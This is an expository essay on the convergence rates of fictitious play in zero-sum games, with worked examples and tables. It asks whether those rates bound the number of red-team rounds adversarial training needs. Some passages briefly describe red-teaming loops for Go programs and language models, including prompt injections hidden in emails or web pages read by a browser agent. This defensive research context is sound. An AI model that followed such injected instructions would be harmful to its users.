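# Do the convergence rates of fictitious play limit how many red-team rounds adversarial training needs?

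## Fictitious play, adversarial training, and three meanings of "bound"

Fictitious play is a procedure for finding equilibrium strategies in two-player games. The players repeat the game, and at each step each picks the action that does best against the average of the other's past actions. G. W. Brown proposed it in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved that same year that the averages always approach equilibrium in zero-sum games. It is harder to determine how fast they do so. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no single power of the number of steps bounds the remaining error in every game.

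Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to attack. An attacker, which may be a person or another model, searches for inputs that make the model fail. Developers retrain the model on those inputs, and the search starts again. Each round takes computing time and money, so developers want to know in advance how many they will need. Because this loop resembles fictitious play, they might be able to use the convergence rates proved for fictitious play to find out. Whether they can depends on how similar the two processes are and what kind of bound each theorem provides.

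### A game between an attacker and a defender

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single matrix of payoffs describes the whole game. Suppose the defender is a developer who can prepare a chatbot for only one of two kinds of attack, harmful requests disguised as role-play or harmful requests written in code. The attacker sends one kind. In the matrix below, 1 means the model resists the attack and 0 means the attack succeeds, so the defender wants a high number and the attacker wants a low one.

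| | Role-play attack | Coded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for role-play | 1 | 0 |
| Prepare for code | 0 | 1 |

Apart from the scale of the payoffs, this is matching pennies, the game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ.

A defender who always prepares for role-play loses every time to an attacker who notices. The defender can avoid this with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over the available actions. A best response is an action that does at least as well as any other against a given opponent strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. In this game's only equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time, and the model resists half of the attacks. This 1/2 is the value of the game, the payoff each side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Reaching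 equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because half of all attacks succeed even against a perfect defender.

The exploitability of a strategy is how much the best opponent can gain against it, relative to the value of the game (here 0.5). If a defender prepares for role-play 70% of the time, the attacker's best response is to always send coded requests. The model resists only 30% of these, so the defender's exploitability is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If an attacker sends coded requests 60% of the time, a defender who always prepares for code resists 60% of the attacks, so the attacker's exploitability is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

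The duality gap combines the two. For a payoff matrix A, a defender's mixture p and an attacker's mixture q, it is

Gap(p, q) = (largest entry of A q) − (smallest entry of Aᵀ p).

The first term is what the defender could get by best-responding to q, and the second is what the attacker could hold the defender to by best-responding to p. Daskalakis and Pan (2014) note in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* that the value of the game always lies between these two terms. The gap is therefore the sum of the two exploitabilities, 0.3 in the example, and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

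### Eight rounds of fictitious play

Let x(t) and y(t) count how often the defender and the attacker have chosen each action in the first t steps. Both start at zero. Writing e(i) for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, Abernethy and colleagues define the update as follows:

- the defender picks an i at which A y(t) is largest, and x(t+1) = x(t) + e(i);
- the attacker picks a j at which Aᵀ x(t) is smallest, and y(t+1) = y(t) + e(j).

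The players' average strategies after t steps are x(t)/t and y(t)/t. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, write the same rule as a running average, in which the newest action gets weight 1/(t+1) and the old average gets the rest. By step 100, a new action shifts the average by about one percentage point. Old choices therefore lose influence only gradually, which is one reason the procedure is slow.

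In the attacker-defender game, the defender prepares for whichever attack has been more frequent, and the attacker sends whichever kind the defender has prepared for less often. When two actions are equally good, both players break the tie by choosing role-play (R) over code (E, for "encoded").

| Round | Defence | Attack | Defence counts (R, E) | Attack counts (R, E) | Defence average | Attack average | Gap |
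|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | R | E | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | R | E | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | E | E | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | E | E | 3, 2 | 1, 4 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | E | E | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.33 |
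| 7 | E | R | 3, 4 | 2, 5 | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.29, 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 8 | E | R | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.25 |

In this game the gap is the largest attack count minus the smallest defence count, divided by the round number. At round 8 that is (5 − 3)/8.

The gap falls unevenly, rising between rounds 2 and 3. At round 6 the defender's average is exactly the equilibrium mixture, so it has zero exploitability and the whole gap of 1/3 comes from the attacker's average. The defender's rule has no check for this and moves the average off equilibrium again in round 7. Only the average improves, because the defender's latest action is always pure, and an attacker who predicted it would beat it every time.

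After the first round, the attacker sends coded requests 5 times in a row, then role-play 9 times, then code 13 times, then role-play 17 times. Each run is four rounds longer than the last because each player has to cancel a larger lead in the counts before the opponent switches. After k complete runs, (2k+1)(k+1) rounds have passed and the gap is exactly 1/(2k+1). The number of rounds grows as k² while the gap shrinks as 1/k, so the gap falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

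Long runs also appear from other starting points. *Learning in Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, works through seven rounds of matching pennies from starting counts of 1.5 and 2. The half-unit offset rules out ties, but one player still shows tails three times and then heads four times.

Convergence here means that the gap goes to zero, but the mixtures can keep moving. If we add a third attack that the model resists a quarter of the time regardless of how the developer prepared it, the value of the game drops to 1/4, and any defender who prepares for role-play between a quarter and three quarters of the time is playing optimally. Moon (2026) proved in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in games of this kind, when play starts from zero counts, the defender's average never settles on one mixture under any tie-breaking rule.

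### One red-team round

A red-team round is one cycle of finding attacks on the current model and retraining the model against them. The board game Go is a clean case because it is itself a zero-sum game. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) started with a superhuman Go program and an adversary from earlier research that could beat it. They fine-tuned the program, playing 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. Then they trained the adversary further against the hardened program until it won most games or reached its compute limit. They ran this cycle nine times.

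Language models go through similar loops. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran four rounds in which one model wrote prompts resembling its earlier successes and a target model answered them. Automatic scorers rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. The researchers then trained the attacker on prompts that drew unsafe answers and the target on answers that were both safe and helpful. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the loop for a commercial browser agent. The attacks are prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads, such as emails or web pages. After an automated attacker discovered a new class of these attacks, the company trained a new version of the agent on them and released it to all users.

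Not every training scheme has countable rounds. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) keeps its phases distinct by freezing the defender while the attacker trains, then freezing the attacker while the defender trains. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacker and a varied group of defenders together, updating both sides at every iteration. The usual measure of progress in this work is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the defending model fail. Definitions vary slightly, and Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a success for the attacker if at least one attack on it works.

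Adversarial training resembles fictitious play. Developers retrain the model on known attacks to try to find a best response to the attacker's past play, then train a new attacker to try to find a best response to the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) makes the game explicit. A reward model scores each prompt and response between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it.

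In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) used fictitious play to train image classifiers. Their attacker looks for the one small distortion that, added to every image, does the most damage on average to all past classifiers. Their classifier minimises its average error over all the distorted datasets so far. They regard ordinary adversarial training as an approximation in which the classifier answers only the most recent attacks. By that standard, a training loop that keeps old attacks in its data is closer to fictitious play than one that discards them. Tseng and colleagues' Go program kept its old attacks, because its training window was long enough to hold games from every earlier round.

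In the update above, both players move at once, whereas in the Go experiment the new adversary trained against the already hardened program. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*, point out that Brown's original procedure also alternated, and that later authors mostly switched to the simultaneous form. Adversarial training still resembles fictitious play only loosely, since a training run finds only an approximate best response and developers usually deploy the latest model instead of an average of all past ones.

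### From a rate to a number of rounds

Three symbols describe convergence rates in theorems about fictitious play. The gap is O(t^(-a)) if, from some step onward, it is at most C t^(-a) for some constant C. It is Ω(t^(-a)) if it is at least c t^(-a) for some positive constant c. It is Θ(t^(-a)) if both hold, usually with different constants. The power a is the rate exponent, and a larger a means faster convergence.

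To turn a rate into a budget, choose a target gap ε and solve C t^(-a) ≤ ε for t. The answer is

t ≥ (C/ε)^(1/a).

If the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. For matching pennies with the tie-breaking rule used above, a is 1/2 and C approaches 1/√2, about 0.71. The formula then gives 5,000 rounds for a gap of 0.01, and the gap first reaches 0.01 at round 5,000. For a gap of 0.1 the formula gives 50 rounds, which is slightly too few, because the gap reaches 0.1 at round 50 but rises above it again at round 55 and stays at or below it only from round 60.

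The exponent has a drastic effect on the count. With C set to 1:

| Rate exponent a | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/3 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1/4 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1/10 | 10 billion | 10^20 |

These figures assume a leading constant of 1, but in practice the constant can matter more than the exponent. For example, a gap of 0.1 t^(-1/3) has a worse exponent than one of 10 t^(-1/2), but it is smaller for the first trillion rounds. The exponent also makes little difference at the scale of real red-teaming. With C = 1, exponents of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 give gaps of 0.33, 0.48 and 0.58 after nine rounds, the number in the Go experiment.

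The O-notation can also omit a very large constant. According to Brandt and colleagues, the constant in the classical upper bound for all zero-sum games includes a factor of 2^(r+s) times the largest payoff, where r and s are the numbers of actions available to the two players. If each player has ten actions and the largest payoff is 1, that factor is above a million.

The number of rounds needed to reach a given gap also depends on the payoff units. Doubling every payoff doubles the gap but leaves the sequence of actions unchanged, as Abernethy and colleagues note for rescaling in general. If matching pennies pays +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the same run of play takes 20,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01. A round count therefore means little unless we know what a payoff of 1 represents.

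### Three readings of the question

A "limit" on the number of red-team rounds may mean an upper bound or a lower bound on the rounds needed. A lower bound may apply to every game or only to some, and the symbols O, Ω and Θ don't specify which games a theorem covers.

If "bound" means a ceiling, the question is how many rounds are always enough. An upper bound that covers all games, such as the one that follows from Robinson's proof, gives that number to a developer who is actually running fictitious play and knows the constant. Training could still finish much sooner, so knowing that some astronomical number of rounds is enough doesn't tell the developer whether ten would be.

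No theorem makes the rate a minimum number of rounds for every game, and small examples show that some games need far fewer. Brandt and colleagues consider symmetric games with two actions per player, in which the better action earns some amount α against the worse one and every other pairing is a draw. Even if both players open with the worse action, both switch to the better one in round 2 and stay there. The gap after t rounds is then 2α/t. With α equal to 1, it reaches 0.01 after 200 rounds, compared with 5,000 for matching pennies. If both players open with the better action, the gap is zero from the start. A red-teaming problem in which one defence beats the alternatives against every attack would be easy in the same way.

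The lower bounds in the literature apply to particular games. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, proved that the gap is Ω(t^(-1/3)) in one game with ten actions per player. Abernethy and colleagues built a separate game for each exponent 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Daskalakis and Pan's result is weaker in one respect, because they showed only that fictitious play "may" be slow on their game, if ties are broken unfavourably. Each of these theorems rules out a fast guarantee covering all games. To conclude that a particular model needs many rounds of red-teaming, one would also have to show that the contest between that model and its attackers has the structure of one of these games.

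All of these lower bounds also apply only to fictitious play, not to every method of solving the game. Daskalakis and Pan note that linear programming computes an equilibrium of any zero-sum game in polynomial time when the payoff matrix is known. Markakis and Santorinaios keep the best responses of fictitious play but choose how much weight the new action gets at each step, and prove that the gap shrinks like 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game. A slow rate for fictitious play is therefore not evidence that a developer who updates the model by a different rule will need as many rounds.

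## Robinson's convergence proof and Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) proves convergence and gives an upper bound on the number of steps. This bound grows very fast with the number of actions. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that a far smaller bound was true, and researchers tried for the next six decades to prove or disprove it.

### Brown's procedure and its running totals

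Brown first described fictitious play in a 1949 RAND Corporation report, as a way to compute the solution of a game. According to *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007), the report mentioned simultaneous moves only briefly, as a minor variant of alternating moves. Robinson's proof covers both versions, so it also applies to the order of play in the Go experiment. Robinson added that alternating moves seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

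The proof tracks two lists of running totals. In the attacker-defender game above, V(t) gives, for each defence, the number of past attacks it would have resisted, and U(t) gives, for each attack, the number of past defences that would have resisted it. In the earlier notation, V(t) = A y(t) and U(t) = Aᵀ x(t), so the defender picks the defence with the largest entry in V(t) and the attacker picks the attack with the smallest entry in U(t).

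If both lists start at zero, the bracket around the value v of the game becomes

min U(t)/t ≤ v ≤ max V(t)/t.

After eight rounds of the worked example, both lists are (3, 5), so the value v lies between 3/8 and 5/8. Brown conjectured that the two bounds always converge to v. We call the difference D(t) = max V(t) − min U(t) the cumulative gap. The duality gap is D(t)/t, so to prove the conjecture, Robinson had to show that D(t) grows more slowly than t.

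### Deleting one row or column at a time

The proof is by induction on the size of the game. If each player has only one action, the two totals are always equal and the gap is zero. For a larger game, we fix a target gap ε and assume the result holds for every smaller game made by deleting rows or columns. Then there is a number of steps T after which the gap in any of these smaller games is below ε/2.

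Robinson then divides the play of the full game into windows of T steps. An action is eligible in a window if it is a best response at some point during that window. She bounds the cumulative gap both when every action is eligible and when at least one is not.

Suppose every action is eligible, and let a be the largest payoff in absolute value. No total can change by more than a in one step. The defence with the lowest total at the end of the window had the highest total at some point within it. Since then, its total has fallen by at most aT and the other defences' totals have risen by at most aT, so the entries of V now lie within 2aT of one another. The same holds for U. The smallest entry of V can't exceed the largest entry of U because, after dividing both by t, the payoff of the two average strategies against each other lies between them. Therefore D ≤ 4aT at the end of the window, however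 large D was at the start.

If some action is not eligible, deleting it would not change what the players do in that window. They are effectively playing a smaller game, and by assumption the gap in a smaller game is below ε/2 after T steps. To apply that assumption in the middle of play, Robinson lets the totals start from nonzero values. She adds a constant to every entry of U so that the smaller game begins with no gap, then subtracts it at the end. D therefore rises by less than εT/2 during the window.

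The worked example contains such a stretch from the end of round 6 to the end of round 9. Coded requests lead the attack counts during it, so preparing for role-play is never a best response and the defender behaves as if that row did not exist. The cumulative gap stays at 2, so the duality gap falls from 2/6 to 2/9.

To finish the proof, find the last window in which every action was eligible. D was at most 4aT at the end of it, and each later window added less than εT/2. After t steps, therefore,

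D(t) < 4aT + εt/2.

Dividing by t, we get a duality gap below ε once t ≥ 8aT/ε. If no window had every action eligible, we replace the 4aT with a smaller bound on the few steps left over before the first window, and the conclusion is the same.

### From the induction to a rate

Robinson did not state a rate, but we can read one off the last inequality. Reaching a gap of ε takes at most 8a/ε times as long as reaching ε/2 in games with one action fewer. Reaching ε/2 in those games takes at most 16a/ε times as long as reaching ε/4 in games with two actions fewer, and so on. An m-by-n game allows k = m + n − 2 deletions before each player has a single action left. Multiplying the factors together gives

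t = (8a/ε)^k × 2^(k(k−1)/2),

and solving for ε gives

gap ≤ 8a × 2^((k−1)/2) × t^(−1/k).

This is the rate O(t^(-1/(m+n-2))), which Wang credits jointly to Robinson and a 1958 analysis by Shapiro. Each extra action adds 1 to k, which multiplies the number of steps by at least 1/ε.

If both players have ten actions, k is 18. With a leading constant of 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 then takes 10^18 steps. A computer that ran a billion steps per second would need about 32 years. At the rate t^(-1/2), with the same constant, reaching that gap would take 100 steps.

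The true constant makes the bound much worse. The table below gives the number of steps that guarantee a gap of 0.1 when the largest payoff is 1.

| Actions per player | Rate exponent | Steps with constant 1 | Steps with the constant from the induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 100 | 12,800 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 10,000 | 2.6 billion |
| 5 | 1/8 | 100 million | 4.5 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1/18 | 10^18 | 2 × 10^80 |

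The factor of 2^(r+s) that Brandt and colleagues report for Shapiro's version is larger still. When each player has ten actions, that factor alone raises the count to about 2 × 10^126. The two constants differ because they come from different versions of the argument, and neither is an estimate of how long fictitious play actually takes. For matching pennies, the induction guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after 12,800 rounds, but in the worked example the gap stays at or below 0.1 from round 60.

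### Why t^(-1/2) seemed plausible

Karlin conjectured that the gap is O(t^(-1/2)) in every zero-sum game, with a constant that could depend on the game but an exponent that stays the same however many actions the players have. Robinson's bound gives this exponent when each player has two actions, since m + n − 2 is then 2. No better exponent could hold for every game, because fictitious play converges no faster than t^(-1/2) in matching pennies.

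Much of the evidence for the conjecture came later, some of it from the study of no-regret methods. A player using such a method does nearly as well over time as the best single action would have done in hindsight. When both players use no-regret methods, the gap typically shrinks like t^(-1/2). One of these methods, follow the perturbed leader, differs from fictitious play only in adding random noise to the totals before each choice.

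That resemblance is suggestive, but the proofs don't apply to fictitious play. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, point out that without the noise, some sequences of opposing moves can make a player do badly for as long as the game lasts. In fictitious play the opponent follows the same rule, so these sequences might never occur. If they never do, Karlin's conjecture would be true for a reason outside the theory of no-regret methods.

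Simulations also supported the conjecture. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono ran fictitious play on 100 random games with ten actions per player, and even the largest gap at each step was consistent with t^(-1/2). Daskalakis and Pan saw the same pattern in preliminary simulations with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. But random games are weak evidence for a claim about all games, because a sample of 100 is unlikely to include a rare and carefully balanced payoff matrix. Both forms of the conjecture failed on such matrices. Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form, which allows any tie-breaking, in 2014, and Wang refuted the weak form in 2025.

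### Continuous time and discrete steps

In the continuous-time version of fictitious play, the players adjust their averages smoothly instead of adding one whole action at a time. According to *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games*, Brown had already argued informally that this version converges. Gjerstad (1996), in *The Rate of Convergence of Continuous Fictitious Play*, worked out its convergence rate for typical games with two actions per player and compared it with the discrete-time rate in one example. Harris (1998), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*, proved that the gap shrinks like 1/t in zero-sum games.

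The reason is that the cumulative gap D, the largest entry of V minus the smallest entry of U, stays constant. Suppose the defender's current best response is row i and the attacker's is column j. The largest entry of V and the smallest entry of U both grow at the rate a(i, j), the payoff when those two actions meet, so D doesn't change. A player switches actions at the instant the new action's total equals the old one's, so D doesn't jump at a switch either. Since D is constant, the duality gap D/t falls like 1/t.

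Harris claimed that the discrete version would converge just as fast, as Markakis and Santorinaios recount, but moving in whole steps slows it down. When both players move at once, each discrete step adds a(i, j) to the totals of both old best responses, which on its own leaves D unchanged. If another defence overtakes the old one partway through the step and ends with a larger total, or another attack ends with a smaller one, D increases. D therefore never decreases in a discrete step.

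Round 15 of the attacker-defender game shows the overshoot. After round 14 the defender has prepared for each attack seven times, so the attacker is indifferent and chooses role-play under the tie-breaking rule. The defender also chooses role-play. The best defence's total rises from 9 to 10 while the lowest attack total stays at 7, so the cumulative gap grows from 2 to 3. In continuous time, the attacker would have begun sending coded requests as soon as the tie appeared.

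Similar overshoots recur throughout the game. Each complete run by the attacker adds 1 to D, so D reaches 5 by round 45 and the duality gap is 5/45, or 1/9. If D had stayed at its initial value of 1, the gap would be 1/45. Because the runs keep getting longer, D grows only as the square root of t, so the duality gap shrinks at the t^(-1/2) rate found earlier.

The difference need not fade as t grows, because each new action moves the averages by about 1/t, which is also the size of the entire gap in continuous time. The errors are therefore as large as the gap itself, and they accumulate. Karlin's conjecture is, in effect, that this accumulation never pushes D above a constant times the square root of t.

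Because D cannot fall, simultaneous fictitious play also needs a minimum number of rounds, and unlike the slow rates, this minimum applies to every zero-sum game. If the gap after the first round is d, reducing it to ε takes at least d/ε rounds, so going from a gap of 1 to 0.1 takes at least ten. This minimum is modest, and it doesn't cover players who take turns, because D can fall when the second player responds to the first player's newest action.

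### A small gap does not mean the right strategies

All these rates describe how payoffs converge. Brandt and colleagues showed that the players' average strategies can behave quite differently, using a game in which both players have the same three actions. The entries below are the row player's payoffs, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | −1 | −ε |
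| Action 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| Action 3 | ε | ε | 0 |

Action 3 beats each of the others by a small margin ε, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose it. Suppose both open with action 1. In hindsight, action 2 would have earned 1 and action 3 only ε, so both switch to action 2. They then draw every round, while the total that action 3 would have earned grows by ε each time. If ε is 2^(-k), that total doesn't catch up with action 2's until round 2^k, so with k = 20 neither player plays the equilibrium action in the first million rounds.

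Yet the duality gap in this game shrinks quickly. Throughout the delay, the largest entry of V is 1 and the smallest entry of U is −1, so the gap is 2/t. After 1,000 rounds it is 0.002, even though neither player has yet chosen action 3, which both should always choose. The players can take so long to find action 3 because they lose very little payoff by ignoring it.

Brandt and colleagues also showed that long delays can occur without tiny payoffs. In these games every payoff is −1, 0 or 1, each player has 2k + 1 actions, and players may not choose an equilibrium action until round 2^k or later. With 41 actions, that is more than a million rounds. This result assumes both an unfavourable opening and unfavourable tie-breaking, while the first assumes only the unfavourable opening. Daskalakis and Pan note that neither result contradicts Karlin's conjecture, because payoffs can still converge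 at t^(-1/2) during the delay.

The gap is therefore the right measure for a developer who cares about how often attacks succeed. A small gap may be of very little help in learning which defences belong in the best possible mixture.

The averages may also never settle, as in the earlier example with a third attack, where preparing for role-play anywhere between 25% and 75% of the time is optimal. Moon simulated 10,000 steps of that game with random tie-breaking, and the defender's average kept swinging between those two limits.

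The swings occur because the defender has no reason to change defences while its average is strictly inside the optimal range. During that time the attacker always uses the third attack, which adds the same amount to every defence's total, so the defender repeats one defence until the average leaves the range. The attacker then returns to one of the other attacks and forces a switch. To move the average from 25% to 75%, the defender has to repeat the same defence for about twice as many rounds as have already passed, so each full swing roughly triples the length of play.

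Moon's theorem applies when one player has a whole region of optimal mixtures, all of which use every action, and that player's average starts outside the region. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution almost never produce such a region, but payoffs limited to a few fixed values, such as pass or fail, can. The mixture never stops changing in these games, so a developer can't wait for it to settle before ending training.

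### What the upper bound gives a planner

Robinson's theorem would assure a developer who could run fictitious play against an attacker that the gap will eventually fall below any fixed positive level, whatever the opening moves and however the players break ties. This is not true of games in general. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018).

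However, the bound is useless for budgeting rounds unless the game is tiny. If the attacker can choose among 1,000 prompts and the developer among 1,000 defences, the bound for reaching a gap of 0.1 is 10^1998 steps, even if its constant is 1. A thousand prompts is also a very small set, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10^60 twenty-word sequences. Grouping attacks into a few broad families would shrink the matrix, but the guarantee would then not cover attackers who search for the best prompt within a family.

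The bracket around the value of the game is more practical than the rate, because it shows how much progress play has made. Robinson observed that the two sides of the bracket don't have to come from the same step. In the worked example, the attacker's average is exactly optimal after round 2 and the defender's after round 6. Someone who had saved both averages would know by round 6 that the game was solved, even though the current averages still had a gap of 1/3. Calculating the defender's side of the bracket, however, requires the payoff of the best attack against the defender's average, so if a red team misses that attack, the model will look safer than it is.

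## How tie-breaking changes the rate

Fictitious play requires each player to choose a best response, but it doesn't specify which one when several are equally good. Daskalakis and Pan found a game in which that choice changes the exponent in the convergence rate. Its payoff matrix is the n-by-n identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The game extends the attacker-defender game from two attack types to n, with the defender still guarding against only one type at a time. In equilibrium both players mix evenly over all n types, and the model resists 1/n of the attacks.

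Daskalakis and Pan proved that, for some way of breaking ties, the gap in this game is Θ(t^(-1/n)). Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono later proved that the gap is Θ(t^(-1/2)) for every n if each player instead breaks ties by a fixed priority order. With ten attack types, the gap for the same matrix can shrink as t^(-1/10) or t^(-1/2), depending on how the players break ties.

As with two types, the defender guards the type the attacker has used most, and the attacker uses the type the defender has guarded least. The duality gap is again D/t, where the cumulative gap D is the highest attack count minus the lowest defence count.

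### Two attack types

In the slow sequence for two types, the defender starts by guarding type 1 and the attacker by using type 2. At every later tie, the tied player picks the action that makes the next gap largest. With two types, this means repeating its previous action.

| Step | Defence counts | Attack counts | D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
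| 12 | 6, 6 | 9, 3 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 20 | 14, 6 | 10, 10 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 30 | 15, 15 | 10, 20 | 5 | 1/6 |

Each row shows the counts just before a tie. After step 2, for example, the defender has guarded both types once, so the attacker is indifferent. It uses type 2 again, which raises D from 1 to 2, whereas switching to type 1 would have kept D at 1.

Ties occur after m(m+1) steps for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each one adds 1 to D. At steps t = 2k(2k−1), such as 2, 12 and 30, the gap is 1/(2k), so it stays close to 1/√t. The exponent is the same as in the earlier worked example, where both players always chose role-play at a tie, but the leading constant is 1 instead of 0.71, so reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 9,900 steps instead of 5,000. No tie-breaking rule can give a worse exponent with two types, because Robinson's bound is t^(-1/2).

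In the table, the gap at steps 2, 12 and 30 comes entirely from the attacker's average, because the defender has guarded both types equally, which is optimal. At steps 6 and 20 it comes entirely from the defender's average, because the attacker's is optimal.

### Folding two types into three

With three attack types, Daskalakis and Pan place runs of the two-type game inside a longer sequence, which they divide into epochs. At the start of an epoch, the defender has guarded every type P times. The attacker has used one type, say type 3, Q times, and no other type more often. The epoch then has two stages:

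1. The attacker uses types 1 and 2 until it has used all three types Q times. The defender keeps guarding type 3, because no other type overtakes it. This stage lasts R = 3(Q − P) steps, and D stays at Q − P.
2. All three types are now equally common among past attacks, so the defender may guard any of them. It restricts itself to types 1 and 2. The attacker does the same, because type 3 now has R extra defences. For 2R steps they play the two-type game as if from the beginning, until the defender has guarded types 1 and 2 R more times each. The three defence counts are then equal again, and a new epoch begins.

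In the second epoch, type 1 is the most used type and takes the role of type 3.

| Step | Defence counts | Attack counts | D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (epoch 1 begins) | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 12 (epoch 2 begins) | 4, 4, 4 | 6, 4, 2 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 18 | 10, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 | 2 | 1/9 |
| 30 (epoch 3 begins) | 10, 10, 10 | 6, 15, 9 | 5 | 1/6 |

The next two epochs begin at step 75, with a gap of 2/15, and at step 165, with a gap of 17/165.

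The cumulative gap from the two-type game adds to the existing gap. In the two-type game, D grows as the square root of the number of steps, so it grows fastest at the start. The players restart that game in every epoch, so they repeat this period of fastest growth each time.

An epoch that begins with cumulative gap D lasts 9D steps and adds about √(6D) to that gap. This increase is proportional to √D, so D grows as i², where i is the number of epochs. The length of an epoch also grows as i², so the total number of steps, t, grows as i³. The average gap per step, D/t, is therefore of order i²/i³ = 1/i, or t^(-1/3).

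The same construction puts slow three-type runs inside the four-type game, and so on. If D grows as t^((n−1)/n) with n types, then with n + 1 types D grows as i^n and t as i^(n+1), so the gap is of order t^(-1/(n+1)). By induction, the rate with n types is Θ(t^(-1/n)). Robinson's bound for the same matrix has the exponent 1/(2n−2), which allows even slower play when n is above 2. With three types, the bound is t^(-1/4) and the construction gives t^(-1/3). Daskalakis and Pan say their result also holds when the players take turns, as they do in most red-teaming loops.

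The leading constant softens these exponents. Carrying the constants through the recursion, the number of steps needed to reach a small gap ε is about

t ≈ 2 / (n! (n−1)! ε^n).

For a gap of 0.01, this gives about 170,000 steps with three types and 1.4 million with four. With a leading constant of 1, the same exponents would give 1 million and 100 million.

### What the tie-breaker has to know

In the construction, the players must break some ties differently from others, even when the positions look the same. The inner two-type game must end exactly when its two defence counts are equal, but the slow sequence has equal counts only at steps 2, 12, 30 and so on. Daskalakis and Pan therefore begin the inner game with padding, in which the players break ties so that the inner game's own cumulative gap stays at 1. They switch to the slow sequence when the number of steps left is one of those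 lengths.

The attacker's choices at steps 9 and 21 in the three-type game show the difference. Each is the third step of an inner game in which the defender has so far guarded each of the two active types once, while the attacker has used one of them twice and the other not at all. At step 9 the attacker switches to the unused type, because the inner game will last only six steps and consists entirely of padding. At step 21 it repeats the type it has already used, because the inner game will last twelve steps. A rule based only on the position in the inner game could not produce both choices. Wang therefore describes the construction as relying on a "time-varying adaptive tie-breaking rule".

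The tie-breaker also has to control both players. In the second stage of each epoch, the defender must ignore a type that is just as good as the others, and the attacker must then break its own ties to suit the same plan.

Random tie-breaking is unlikely to follow such a plan for long. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations of the identity game with random tie-breaking suggested a rate of t^(-1/2). Their simulations with random payoff matrices, described earlier, do not test tie-breaking, because exact ties almost never occur after the first step when payoffs come from a continuous distribution. The paper reports both sets of simulations in one sentence, without figures, and proves nothing about random tie-breaking.

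### Why a fixed priority order is faster

Suppose each player ranks the attack types once, possibly in a different order from the other player, and always breaks ties by picking the highest-ranked option. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that the gap in the identity game is then at most 8/√t, however many types there are. The t^(-1/2) rate also holds for any diagonal matrix with positive entries, which would describe a defence that works better against some types than others. Abernethy and colleagues point out that functions for finding a minimum or maximum usually return the first one by default, so ordinary code breaks ties in a fixed order even if nobody chose one.

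When ties are broken in a fixed order, play repeats a regular cycle. Suppose the attacker is using attack type i and the defender is guarding against it. Each step makes i more common among past attacks, so the defender keeps guarding against it. Each step also adds to the defences against i, so the attacker eventually switches to a less guarded type j. The defender switches to j only once it has become the most common past attack, and the cycle starts again.

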